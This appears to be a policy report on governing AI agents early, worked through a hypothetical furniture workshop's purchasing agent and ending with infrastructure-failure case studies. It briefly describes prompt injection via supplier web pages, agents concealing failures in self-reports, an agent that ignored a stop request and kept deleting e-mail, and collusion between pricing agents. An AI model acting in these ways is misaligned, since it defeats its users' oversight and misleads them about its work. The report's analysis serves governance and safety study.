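# Agentic AI systems and the case for governance before harms become visible

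## What is an AI agent, and what does governing it before harm mean?

An AI agent, or agentic AI system, is an AI model that is connected to tools, memory and permissions and pursues a goal by taking a series of actions. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of writing to generate text. On its own, it only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary software that acts on the text, for instance by sending a message, changing a file or paying a bill. Development picked up sharply in 2025, which industry leaders called "the year of the AI agent", according to the law and policy site Just Security.

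There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Mohanty (2026) declines to offer one in *Governing AI Agents*, arguing that the characteristics of agents change too fast for a static definition to hold. Singapore's government also acknowledges the lack of consensus in its January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI, and instead lists common features: some independent planning, and action over several steps towards a goal set by a user.

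### The agent loop and a purchasing agent

A furniture workshop with a dozen employees might use an AI agent for purchasing. The agent reads the firm's e-mail, compares suppliers, places orders and pays from the firm's account.

The owner types an instruction to keep three weeks' worth of varnish in the store and spend as little as possible. The surrounding software passes this to the model, together with any standing instructions and a list of the tools available (search the mailbox, open a web page, fill in an order form, make a payment). The model cannot use these tools itself, so it generates a plan and a request for the software to use one of them, say to search the mailbox for recent quotes. The software runs the search and adds the results, three quotes and an old complaint about a late delivery, to the text that the model receives next. The model uses this longer text to generate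 another request, perhaps to open a fourth supplier's website, and the software carries that out too. The cycle continues through the order form and the payment until the model generates a message that the job is complete, or until a limit in the software stops it. Such a limit might be a maximum number of steps, or a rule that a person must approve any payment above €500.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed articles, describes this cycle as perception, reasoning, action and learning. In most agents, "learning" during a task means that the text the model works from changes, while the model itself stays the same. The software may also keep a store of notes, the agent's memory, for later runs. An error that enters the text early in a task, such as a wrong price, is still there in later steps.

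A system that only answers takes in a question, produces text and stops, and a person does whatever comes next. In Raji and Bashir's travel example, a generative system writes an itinerary, while an agent also makes the bookings and checks them against the traveller's other appointments. In the workshop, a chatbot might recommend the wrong varnish, but somebody would still have to order it, whereas the purchasing agent would place the order itself.

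That delivery involves several parties. The developer is the AI company that builds the model and the agent (in practice often two companies). The deployer is a bookkeeping software vendor that offers the agent to its small-business customers and connects it to their mailboxes and bank accounts. The workshop is the user, because the agent acts on its behalf. If the workshop had installed the agent itself, it would be both deployer and user. The agent also affects outsiders. Suppliers win or lose orders, or receive one that nobody at the workshop meant to place. The agent reads letters that customers wrote to a person, and the bank has to process the payments. None of these outsiders chose the agent, and most will not know it exists.

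### What makes a system more agentic

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) treated agency as a matter of degree. They named four characteristics and counted a system as more agentic the more of them it has, particularly in combination. Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the review. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest, so the person no longer needs to say which papers matter and doesn't get the chance to.

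Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it. A standing order for ten tins of varnish a month from one named supplier leaves the system nothing to decide, while "Keep us in varnish and spend as little as possible" leaves it to choose the supplier, brand, quantity and timing, and whether to haggle. Some instructions leave much more to the agent. One expert told Mohanty that an agent given the sentence "I want to throw a party" can infer the reason, the guests and the theme, then send the invitations and buy the supplies.

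Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a person in between. The purchasing agent scores high because it moves money. Directness is the easiest of the four to reduce. Under the €500 rule, the agent makes small purchases itself but only proposes large ones. Mohanty mentions such monetary limits as one possible constraint. Directness is close to what most people mean by autonomy, which is how far an agent acts without a person approving each step, but Chan and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency. Many factory robots are autonomous without being agentic, because they run for long periods without an operator but their actions affect only the product on the line.

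Chan and colleagues define goal-directedness as the degree to which a system acts *as if* someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. This definition applies whether or not software has intentions. If the vendor tunes the purchasing agent to lower the monthly bill, the agent will favour whatever lowers it. A supplier's reliability, or twenty years of good relations with the owner's father, will affect the agent's choices only if someone has included it in the objective or the instructions.

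The last characteristic, long-term planning, covers decisions that depend on one another over time, and predictions over a long horizon. An agent plans in this sense when it orders double in March because prices rise in April, or concentrates orders on a single supplier to qualify for a discount in the autumn. Errors also become more likely as the number of steps grows. An industry leader whom Mohanty interviewed described the danger as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps. This approximates a standard formula. If each step goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1% and fifty steps, the chance is about 40%. Real steps are not independent, and agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the figure shows only how quickly small error rates add up.

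Chan and colleagues argue that people and companies remain fully responsible for software even when it is called an agent, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They use the word to counter the mistaken belief that developers fully control what their systems do.

### Use and task length in late 2026

Agents spread quickly through businesses in 2025. Figures from the consulting firm KPMG, cited by Raji and Bashir, put the share of organisations that had deployed them at about 11% in the first quarter and 42% in the third. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, provides unusually detailed evidence for late 2026 from its own researchers, who hand much of their coding to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. A Russian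 press account of the same data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that by mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once. The agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

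These numbers are weak evidence of how well agents would work in a furniture workshop. OpenAI measured its own products as used by its own experts, who may have delegated different kinds of tasks as the models improved. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of new models to 25% for writing the code that runs finished ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks complete can still contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix. The adoption figures are even less reliable. Because there is no agreed definition of an agent, two firms that report having deployed agents may be running very different software. The often-repeated finding that 82% of organisations will integrate agents within one to three years, which appears in *AI Agents in Action* (2025), comes from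 a survey of executives about their plans.

The best-known measure of the length of task an agent can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives each agent a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The tasks come from programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, so they don't include errands such as buying varnish. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Raising an agent's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it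 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A 50% success rate is also low for an agent that spends money. According to an argument in Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, unsupervised commercial use requires reliability somewhere between 95% and 99.9%. The tasks that agents can complete are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares task lengths at 80% success. METR's chart shows about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic built in early 2026, while the figures for real tasks are about nine minutes inside Google and sixteen inside OpenAI. Naam is a critic of forecasts of fast AI progress, and he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards himself to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The comparison is also loose, because METR's times are those of generally skilled programmers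 and a specialist may need only a tenth as long, but the gap is still too large to ignore.

METR has since tried to cover messier work. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, including the design of new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although the newest models did better than those of a year earlier. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) consider many existing evaluation practices ill-suited to systems that act over time and pursue open-ended goals. Agents can evidently do hours of well-defined computer work some of the time, but none of these measurements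 shows how reliably they would run a small firm's purchasing.

### Before harm, after harm, and before anyone notices

Chan and colleagues argued in 2023 for anticipating harms from agentic systems instead of only responding to them. The examples available then were products such as AutoGPT, a program that chained together calls to a language model to carry out a task on someone's computer. They argued that companies would build and deploy agentic systems whether or not anyone had thought through the consequences, because a system that needs less human intervention is cheaper to run. They also observed that regulators had concentrated on salient risks and had done little to prepare for advances in capability. They acknowledged two counterarguments: people had long been overoptimistic about AI, and the models of the day planned poorly. They predicted only that existing methods, applied with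 more data and computing power, would probably produce appreciably more agentic systems, not that vastly more agentic ones would arrive soon. Events have borne out that modest forecast, but this does not yet show that rules should have come first.

Governance before harm (lawyers say *ex ante*) means rules, standards and institutions that apply before anyone has shown damage. For the purchasing agent, the vendor might have to test it against forged invoices before selling it, cap its payments and keep a log of every order. Governance after harm (*ex post*) means liability, penalties and corrections that follow damage. For example, a supplier might sue over a cancelled order, a regulator might fine the vendor, or the developer might repair the fault. A duty to keep logs applies from the first day, whereas a claim for compensation requires a loss that someone can prove. The same rule can be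 seen as either kind, because a law that parliament passes after one scandal is in force before the next.

Work on governance before harm includes anticipatory governance and proposals for agent infrastructure. Anticipatory governance is a school of thought about preparing institutions for several possible futures of a technology. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes agent infrastructure as systems that attribute agents' actions, shape their interactions, and detect and remedy harm.

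"Before harm" is still ambiguous, because damage can occur long before it becomes visible. Suppose that in March the purchasing agent starts paying a fraudster who imitates a real supplier's invoices, €90 at a time. The workshop loses money from then on, but the owner doesn't notice that the varnish bill looks high until November. In January the accountant traces the payments, and the workshop corrects the settings but, out of embarrassment, tells nobody. Visible harm is damage that someone has noticed, traced to its cause and reported. This harm was never reported, so it is still not visible, and a regulator counting reported incidents would miss it.

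Some harms are hard to see even for someone who is looking. Chan and colleagues point to evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each decision was small, and a tenant with a slightly higher rent had no particular reason to suspect software. A government that waits for visible harm may therefore act long after the harm began, and even rules adopted before any harm is visible may come after much of it has occurred.

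The case for governing AI agents early is that infrastructure failures tend to come to light only after they have done damage, and that agents are coming to resemble infrastructure in this respect. On this view, governments, developers and deployers should put rules, standards and institutions for agents in place before the harms are visible, and accept that the evidence will be incomplete.

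## Why are agents harder to oversee than systems that only answer?

Oversight is the ability of a responsible person or body to know what an agent does, to judge it, and to stop or correct it. A chatbot's user has much of this ability by default. The answer may be wrong, and fluent writing can hide the mistake, but the user can see all of it and take as long as they like before acting on it. The purchasing agent acts without that pause, so the workshop's owner has to add it back deliberately, which is hard for several reasons.

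### Volume and approval

The most obvious obstacle to overseeing an agent is time. Suppose the purchasing agent carries out 600 actions a day, counting every e-mail it opens, web page it loads and form it fills in. If the owner spends 30 seconds checking each action, the review takes five hours a day, and an owner with that much time for purchasing wouldn't need the agent.

The owner could check a sample instead. Half an hour a day covers 60 actions, one in ten. If a fraudster collects €90 a week with forged invoices, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that the sample misses all of the first ten payments, and a payment it does include is caught only if it looks wrong. Checking only payments is a better use of the half hour, since there may be no more than a dozen a day. But the request on the owner's screen will be something like "pay €90 to Northern Varnish, invoice 4471", which looks ordinary.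 The suspicious item is an e-mail from the week before, announcing that the supplier had changed banks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an old problem, that few people read permission screens, and a new one, that the action may not contain the information a reviewer needs.

People also tend to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of aviation and monitoring work found that operators overlooked problems that automated systems had failed to flag and followed bad advice from those systems.

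*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on how well people review AI suggestions. The 2,784 participants, recruited online, checked suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. The suggestions were labelled as coming from AI, and the researchers controlled their quality. They varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether accuracy earned a bonus. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply corrections. The bonus had no consistent effect. Attitude was the best predictor of performance, with people sceptical of AI catching errors more reliably than people who favoured automation. A business owner who buys a purchasing agent out of enthusiasm for AI will therefore probably be one of the weaker reviewers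 of its work.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks similar to their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The workshop's owner knows varnish and is spending their own money, so they are closer to the experts. This is somewhat reassuring for a dozen payments a day, but much less so for 600 actions.

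*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the workshop's case. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds were in charge of a simulated assistant for a scripted day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 served the participants' assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved 40% of the requests that went beyond the task.

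Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Nearly nine in ten people in the group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that item, the figure falls to 32%. No real money was at stake, so participants may have taken less care than with their own accounts. But they faced only 18 requests and had no time to get tired. They spent 142 seconds on the whole day's decisions, about eight seconds each. At that pace, the owner could review the purchasing agent's 600 actions in about 80 minutes, but an owner who did no better than these participants would approve a third or more of the unrequested purchases.

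Reducing the number of requests did not obviously help. In another group, an AI model approved routine actions itself and sent participants only ten requests, including all seven for actions that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Participants in the third group could write standing rules, but they mostly chose to be asked each time.

With longer use, people develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that two companies that sell agents, Anthropic and Perplexity, both call this a core vulnerability. Users can often turn the approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 80 in which the user had let the software approve everything automatically, often because the alternative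 was hundreds of requests per session. In another 31, the request showed a command but not how it would affect the files. Because the study covered only cases where something went wrong, it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, but it does show that some users turn off approval when it becomes a nuisance.

More requests for approval can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention wears out, and finds that software that refers five hundred actions a day to the reviewer has a worse outcome than software that refers five. This is a calculation, not a study of real reviewers, and the best number of referrals would depend on how quickly a particular person tires. In the workshop, each request to approve opening a web page leaves the owner with less attention for checking the next payment.

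People who oversee agents also lose skill, though over years rather than hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to agents an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails. An owner who hasn't compared varnish quotes for two years no longer knows what varnish costs. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from programmers' accounts of their own work. How fast a purchasing manager's judgement fades is still unknown.

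### What one company's usage data show

The best evidence on how people supervise agents outside the laboratory comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The paper draws on data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, where the company can follow a session from beginning to end. It also uses a sample of 998,481 individual tool requests made through Anthropic's API, which connects other companies' software to its models.

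Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops). Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that a legal requirement to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in that conclusion, but the experiments on approval support it.

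The interpretation is plausible, but the data also fit less reassuring ones. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the agent enough to keep using it. Not every interruption catches an error. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Automatic approval is also ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

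A usage log cannot show how many harmful actions users failed to notice, which is the number that would settle the matter. It records when users clicked "approve" or interrupted the agent, but not whether they read the request or when they should have interrupted and didn't. The API data is even more limited. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests into one agent's session, and often could not tell a real financial trade from a test. It estimated that 73% of tool requests had a person involved in some way, but the true share is probably lower because Anthropic's own model made that classification and sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

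Even within these limits, people supervised complex tasks less, although supervision mattered more there. They were involved in 87% of requests on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. This may be partly because approving each step becomes less practical as steps multiply, and experienced users may submit a disproportionate share of the complex jobs. Nearly half of the requests concerned software engineering, where a person can run the finished program to see if it works. The workshop's owner has no such test for whether the varnish was the right one at a fair price, and so may never learn, as a programmer can, when to step in.

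### Errors over many steps

Small error rates add up quickly over many steps, as the earlier fifty-step example showed. The table gives the chance that every step succeeds at other error rates and in longer tasks, assuming errors are independent.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps all right | 100 steps all right | 600 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 5% |
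| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 55% |

The last column shows the workshop's whole day. Even at 99.9%, nearly half of all days contain an error, and the owner does not know where it is.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. Real errors cluster, because a task that is unusual in one respect tends to be difficult throughout. Suppose the agent is 99.9% reliable per step on nine tasks out of ten, but only 91% reliable on the tenth, such as an order from a foreign supplier with unfamiliar paperwork. The average is still about 99%, but the chance of completing a random 100-step task without error is about 81%, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent, because nearly all of the failures fall on the difficult tenth. Fewer failed tasks reduce the owner's bill, but the effect on oversight is mixed. Most tasks go well, which encourages trust, yet the agent almost certainly gets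 something wrong on the task that needs attention. The owner could not tell from a vendor's average reliability figure which kind of task is under way.

Recovery changes the result even more. If the agent or the surrounding software detects and repairs 90% of errors before they matter, a 1% error rate per step effectively falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing a 100-step task correctly rises from 37% to 90%. If half of the errors are repaired, the chance is 61%. Whether recovery works depends on the kind of error. If an order form lacks a postcode, the supplier's website rejects it, and the model receives the rejection in its next input and can try again. But a payment to a fraudster's account goes through with no sign of a mistake, and the money may be gone by the time anyone notices.

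Other errors stay hidden inside the task. If an agent misreads a price at step 12, the error may determine which supplier it chooses at step 30 and the payment it makes at step 80, while the owner sees only a message that the varnish is on its way. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that reviewing final outputs does not reliably catch such errors, and that agents' reports on their own work sometimes conceal failures. To find the misread price, somebody has to go back through the steps, which again takes five hours.

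### Hidden information, discretion and loyalty

Employers faced much of this problem long before computers, because they give work to people they cannot watch all day. Economists call it the principal–agent problem. The principal, who delegates, and the agent, who acts, know different things and may want different things. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article by Noam Kolt that shares its title with Mohanty's work, applies this theory and the common law of agency to AI agents.

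The first problem is hidden information, both before and after the work. The owner can't easily tell in advance whether a general-purpose agent is any good at buying varnish. Afterwards, the owner knows what the varnish cost but not whether a better offer was available. American law requires human agents to tell their principals the relevant facts that they know or should know. Kolt points out that it is unclear how to apply this duty to software, because researchers have not settled how to establish what an AI model "knows" or whether the model reports it accurately.

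Discretion is unavoidable as well. "Spend as little as possible" doesn't specify whether the agent may buy from a competitor's subsidiary or accept a brand that takes two days longer to dry. Human agents are legally expected to interpret such instructions reasonably and, in some circumstances, to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but adds that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Too many questions would also bring back the problem of volume.

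A dishonest human buyer might take a supplier's kickback. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest, but notes that they can fail their users without it. The private companies that build them have their own interests. If the bookkeeping vendor earned a commission from one varnish supplier and tuned the agent to favor that supplier, the owner would face a conflict of interest without knowing it. An agent may also pass part of the job, such as comparing prices, to another agent that the owner knows even less about.

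Employers manage human agents with rewards and penalties, and Kolt argues that these work poorly on software. A bonus gives a human buyer a reason to find better prices, but a program does not by default value money. Developers could train it to value its own funds, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver observed that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. A bad purchase by an AI agent is also often a failure of competence, such as misreading an unfamiliar invoice, which a bonus would not fix.

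Dismissal and reputation are also weaker checks on an AI agent than on an employee. An employee behaves better beforehand because they fear for their job and their name in the trade, but an AI agent does not by default have such fears. The owner can switch the agent off to prevent further damage, but the workshop may then struggle if nobody there remembers how to place the orders. The companies behind the agent do care about money and reputation, so any discipline has to reach the agent through them.

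The comparison with employment has limits. Raji and Bashir object that such approaches rest on the common law and leave out civil, religious and customary legal systems. The economic half of the argument applies more widely, since hidden information and discretion don't depend on a country's courts. The comparison also leaves out that an agent's operator, unlike an employer, can rewrite the agent's instructions and have the change apply from the next task onwards.

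### Parts that change during use

A safety inspector can approve a table saw because the saw in the workshop will be the same as the one tested. The purchasing agent is harder to approve because the system can change from day to day. The model may stay the same, but the system also includes the tools available that day, the notes left from earlier tasks, and the e-mails and web pages it has fetched. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study that Microsoft funded, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) add that an agent may recruit other AI systems as assistants while it works. They cite the term "runtime behavioural drift" for shifts in an agent's conduct that can occur as interactions accumulate.

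New tools show the gap this leaves. Many agents find tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, under which a program lists what it can do. Yan notes that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description match its effects. In a technical test alongside the experiment on approval, Yan had an AI model sort tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. In simulations of a rule that forbade a whole category, the sorting let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped. The figure could be lower in practice, because the test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, or higher, because nobody was trying to deceive the model.

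Text from outside can also misdirect an agent. The model receives the owner's instruction and a supplier's web page as parts of the same text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which to follow. Outside text that the agent takes for an instruction is called a prompt injection. For example, a line on a web page might tell purchasing agents to treat the site as their preferred supplier, or to send it the prices other suppliers quoted. The people who approve an agent cannot check pages written after they approve it.

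Responsibility for the changing parts is also divided. According to Reed and colleagues, the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, the deployer adapts it without fully knowing those weaknesses, and the user knows the business but little about the weaknesses or the adaptations. Commercial secrecy keeps them from sharing some of this knowledge. Some risks arise only from the combination of parts, so no single company could have reported them. A vendor can make approval cover more of what runs by keeping the model version fixed and limiting the agent to a short list of tools and suppliers, but the workshop then loses some of the flexibility for which it bought the agent.

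### Effects between agents

The problems described so far occur inside one workshop, and an owner with enough time and skill could in principle find them. Even that owner would not see some effects, because they arise between agents that belong to different people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides multi-agent failures into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as when two agents of one firm both order the month's varnish. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, for example when several workshops' agents each hoard a scarce product. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, for example between sellers' pricing agents that keep prices high.

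Suppose forty workshops use the same purchasing agent, and a trade website reports a possible shortage of varnish. Each agent doubles its order, which its instructions reasonably allow. The supplier's pricing agent responds to the demand by raising the price, and the purchasing agents treat the rising price as a reason to buy sooner. An owner who checked the log would find a sensible early purchase in a rising market, and the supplier's log would look just as sensible. Only someone who could see all the orders at once would notice that the agents had together produced a shortage, and no one in this example can.

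This example combines two of the risk factors that Hammond and colleagues describe: feedback between systems that adapt to one another, and similar agents that fail in the same way at the same time. They also point out that errors tolerable in one system can compound across a network, and that agents faithful to their own users can still conflict when those users' interests differ. The market could therefore go wrong even if every owner supervised their agent perfectly.

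How much this matters depends on how many agents deal with each other. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare and that many worked in tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Their report describes possible failures, illustrated with real cases and experiments, but does not estimate how often they occur. Agents have spread since then, and OpenAI's researchers now commonly run several at once, but agents directed by one person differ from agents trading on behalf of strangers. The rent-setting software mentioned earlier is a better warning because it suggests that ordinary algorithms can already shift prices without any single tenant or landlord seeing the overall effect.

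### Where software is easier to oversee than an employee

A sceptic can reply that employees are harder to oversee than AI agents. The workshop's former buyer kept prices in his head, made deals by telephone and could not have explained last March's order if asked. Nobody could test him on a thousand forged invoices before he started. An AI agent can keep a record of everything it does, the vendor can test copies of it, and the owner can pause it at any point. Each of these advantages depends on somebody having prepared for it.

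The software that runs the purchasing agent passes along every request and result, so it can keep exact records of them all cheaply. The bookkeeping vendor, which operates that software, can therefore reconstruct what happened far better than an employer could with a human buyer. Others in the chain may have much less information. Anthropic, which supplies the model, sees separate requests that it cannot reliably join into a session. As with a human buyer, even a complete log is better evidence of what the agent did than of why. The model can generate an explanation of each choice, but Reed and colleagues warn that the explanation may have no connection with how the choice was made.

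Because an agent can be copied, a vendor can test it far more extensively than an employer can test a job applicant. The vendor can run the same agent against a thousand forged invoices overnight, change one instruction and run it again. How well the results apply to a workshop depends on how closely its suppliers, tools and correspondence resemble those in the test. Mitchell and colleagues argue that most deployers cannot afford comprehensive testing of agents over many steps. A large vendor with thousands of similar customers could spread the cost across them, but a firm that assembled its own agent probably could not.

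Pausing an agent works if the switch is part of the software around the model. A typed request to stop is only more text for the model to process. Yan recounts how an agent kept deleting a researcher's e-mail after she told it to stop. An off switch in the surrounding software is faster and more reliable than any instruction to an employee. But it can't reverse a payment that has already gone through, so it is most useful when someone has set the agent to wait before irreversible steps.

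Software's main advantage for oversight is that other software can read its records. A simple program can compare the account number on every payment with the one on file for that supplier. It checks all 600 actions the same way and costs almost nothing. This works for questions with exact answers, but deciding whether a purchase was wise takes judgement, which has to come from either a person with limited time or a second AI model. Kolt regards AI monitors as promising but notes that they can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor, and that people may trust the arrangement more than it deserves.

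In the workshop's fraud, the payment records contained the fraudster's account number from the first forged invoice in March. Comparing it with the number on file would have caught the fraud that day, but nobody had set up that check, and the accountant didn't read the records until January.

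## Why do infrastructure failures often come to light only after harm?

The workshop's fraud went on for months even though the evidence was in its payment records. Operators of power grids, reactors and stock markets have missed warnings in similar ways. Researchers explain these failures in several ways and disagree about how much anyone could have known beforehand.

### Why people miss the fault

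People rarely think about the systems they depend on until those systems stop working. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, treat this as one of eight characteristics of infrastructure. The other seven are that it sits inside other structures, supports a task without having to be set up again each time, reaches beyond a single place or event, follows shared standards, grows out of older systems, shapes working habits, and is something newcomers to a community learn to take for granted. Star and Ruhleder also argue that infrastructure is a relationship, not a type of object, so they ask *when* something is infrastructure rather than what is. For example, the water supply is infrastructure to someone cooking dinner, but it is what a plumber works on.

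This explains why users don't look for faults, but not why professionals miss them, such as plumbers who look at pipes all day. *Now You See It* (2021) questions the common idea that breakdown reveals infrastructure, and draws attention to the constant maintenance and repair that keep technology working. Maintenance staff may know about a fault long before the public does, in which case the difficulty is getting someone to act on it.

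In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the sociologist Barry Turner (1976) studied how whole organisations overlook danger by examining the public inquiries into three disasters. One was at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people. A local council engineer had warned of the danger in writing three years earlier. Turner called the time before a disaster its incubation period, when events that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard accumulate and people ignore or misread them. The retrospective *Barry Turner* gives his explanations for this. A conspicuous problem may distract from a larger one, and staff may dismiss complaints from outsiders. Information gets lost when many parties each hold some of it. People also break outdated rules and are reluctant to fear the worst.

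The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished active failures, which do immediate damage, from latent failures, which lie dormant until other conditions coincide with them. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. The crew's oversight was an active failure, but the crew was also overworked and understaffed, and managers were pressing it to keep to a tight schedule. Reason cites a nuclear industry analysis of 180 significant events, which found that operators had initiated only about 8% of the 387 root causes. The industry classified those causes itself, after the fact, but the imbalance is large.

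Reason also explains why managers leave latent failures in place. Spending on production brings quick and fairly certain results, while spending on safety may have no visible effect for years. A year without an accident can mean the precautions worked or the company was lucky. Extra safeguards can make matters worse by hiding the state of the system from the people who run it.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, studied failures that inspecting each part would not reveal. His *Accidents, Normal* describes systems that are both complex, so small faults interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so there is little time or slack to stop a fault from spreading. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, because someone else can take the class if a lecturer falls ill. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, four failures combined to melt over half of the reactor core. The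 operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

Perrow's two concepts, interactive complexity and tight coupling, are hard to measure. They may not be fully independent, according to the updated edition of Turner's book, quoted in *Barry Turner*, and *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity. People also often cite Perrow for more than he claimed. He thought most accidents were preventable component failures, and he did not count Bhopal or Chernobyl among the unavoidable ones.

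Reason thought that people who know a system and have access to it could find its latent failures before an accident. Perrow thought that in some systems no amount of searching would reveal every dangerous combination. Downer (2010) goes further in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, using the case of an Aloha Airlines jet whose fuselage failed in flight in 1988 to argue that some failures involve no error and that nobody could have foreseen them, even in principle. If Reason is right, inspection before harm is very valuable. If Perrow or Downer is right, inspection will miss some failures, so limiting how far they can spread becomes more important.

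### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power cut hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's start to the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility.

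Shortly after 14:14, the software that alerted FirstEnergy's operators to equipment faults stopped working. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, so the operators took the silence to mean that all was well. The main server failed at 14:41. The stalled software moved to the backup server, which failed at 14:54. Both failures automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but did not check with the operators that the alarms worked. An operator first told them about the missing alarms at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid one. Those 88 minutes are the detection lag, the time between a failure and its discovery by someone able to act on it.

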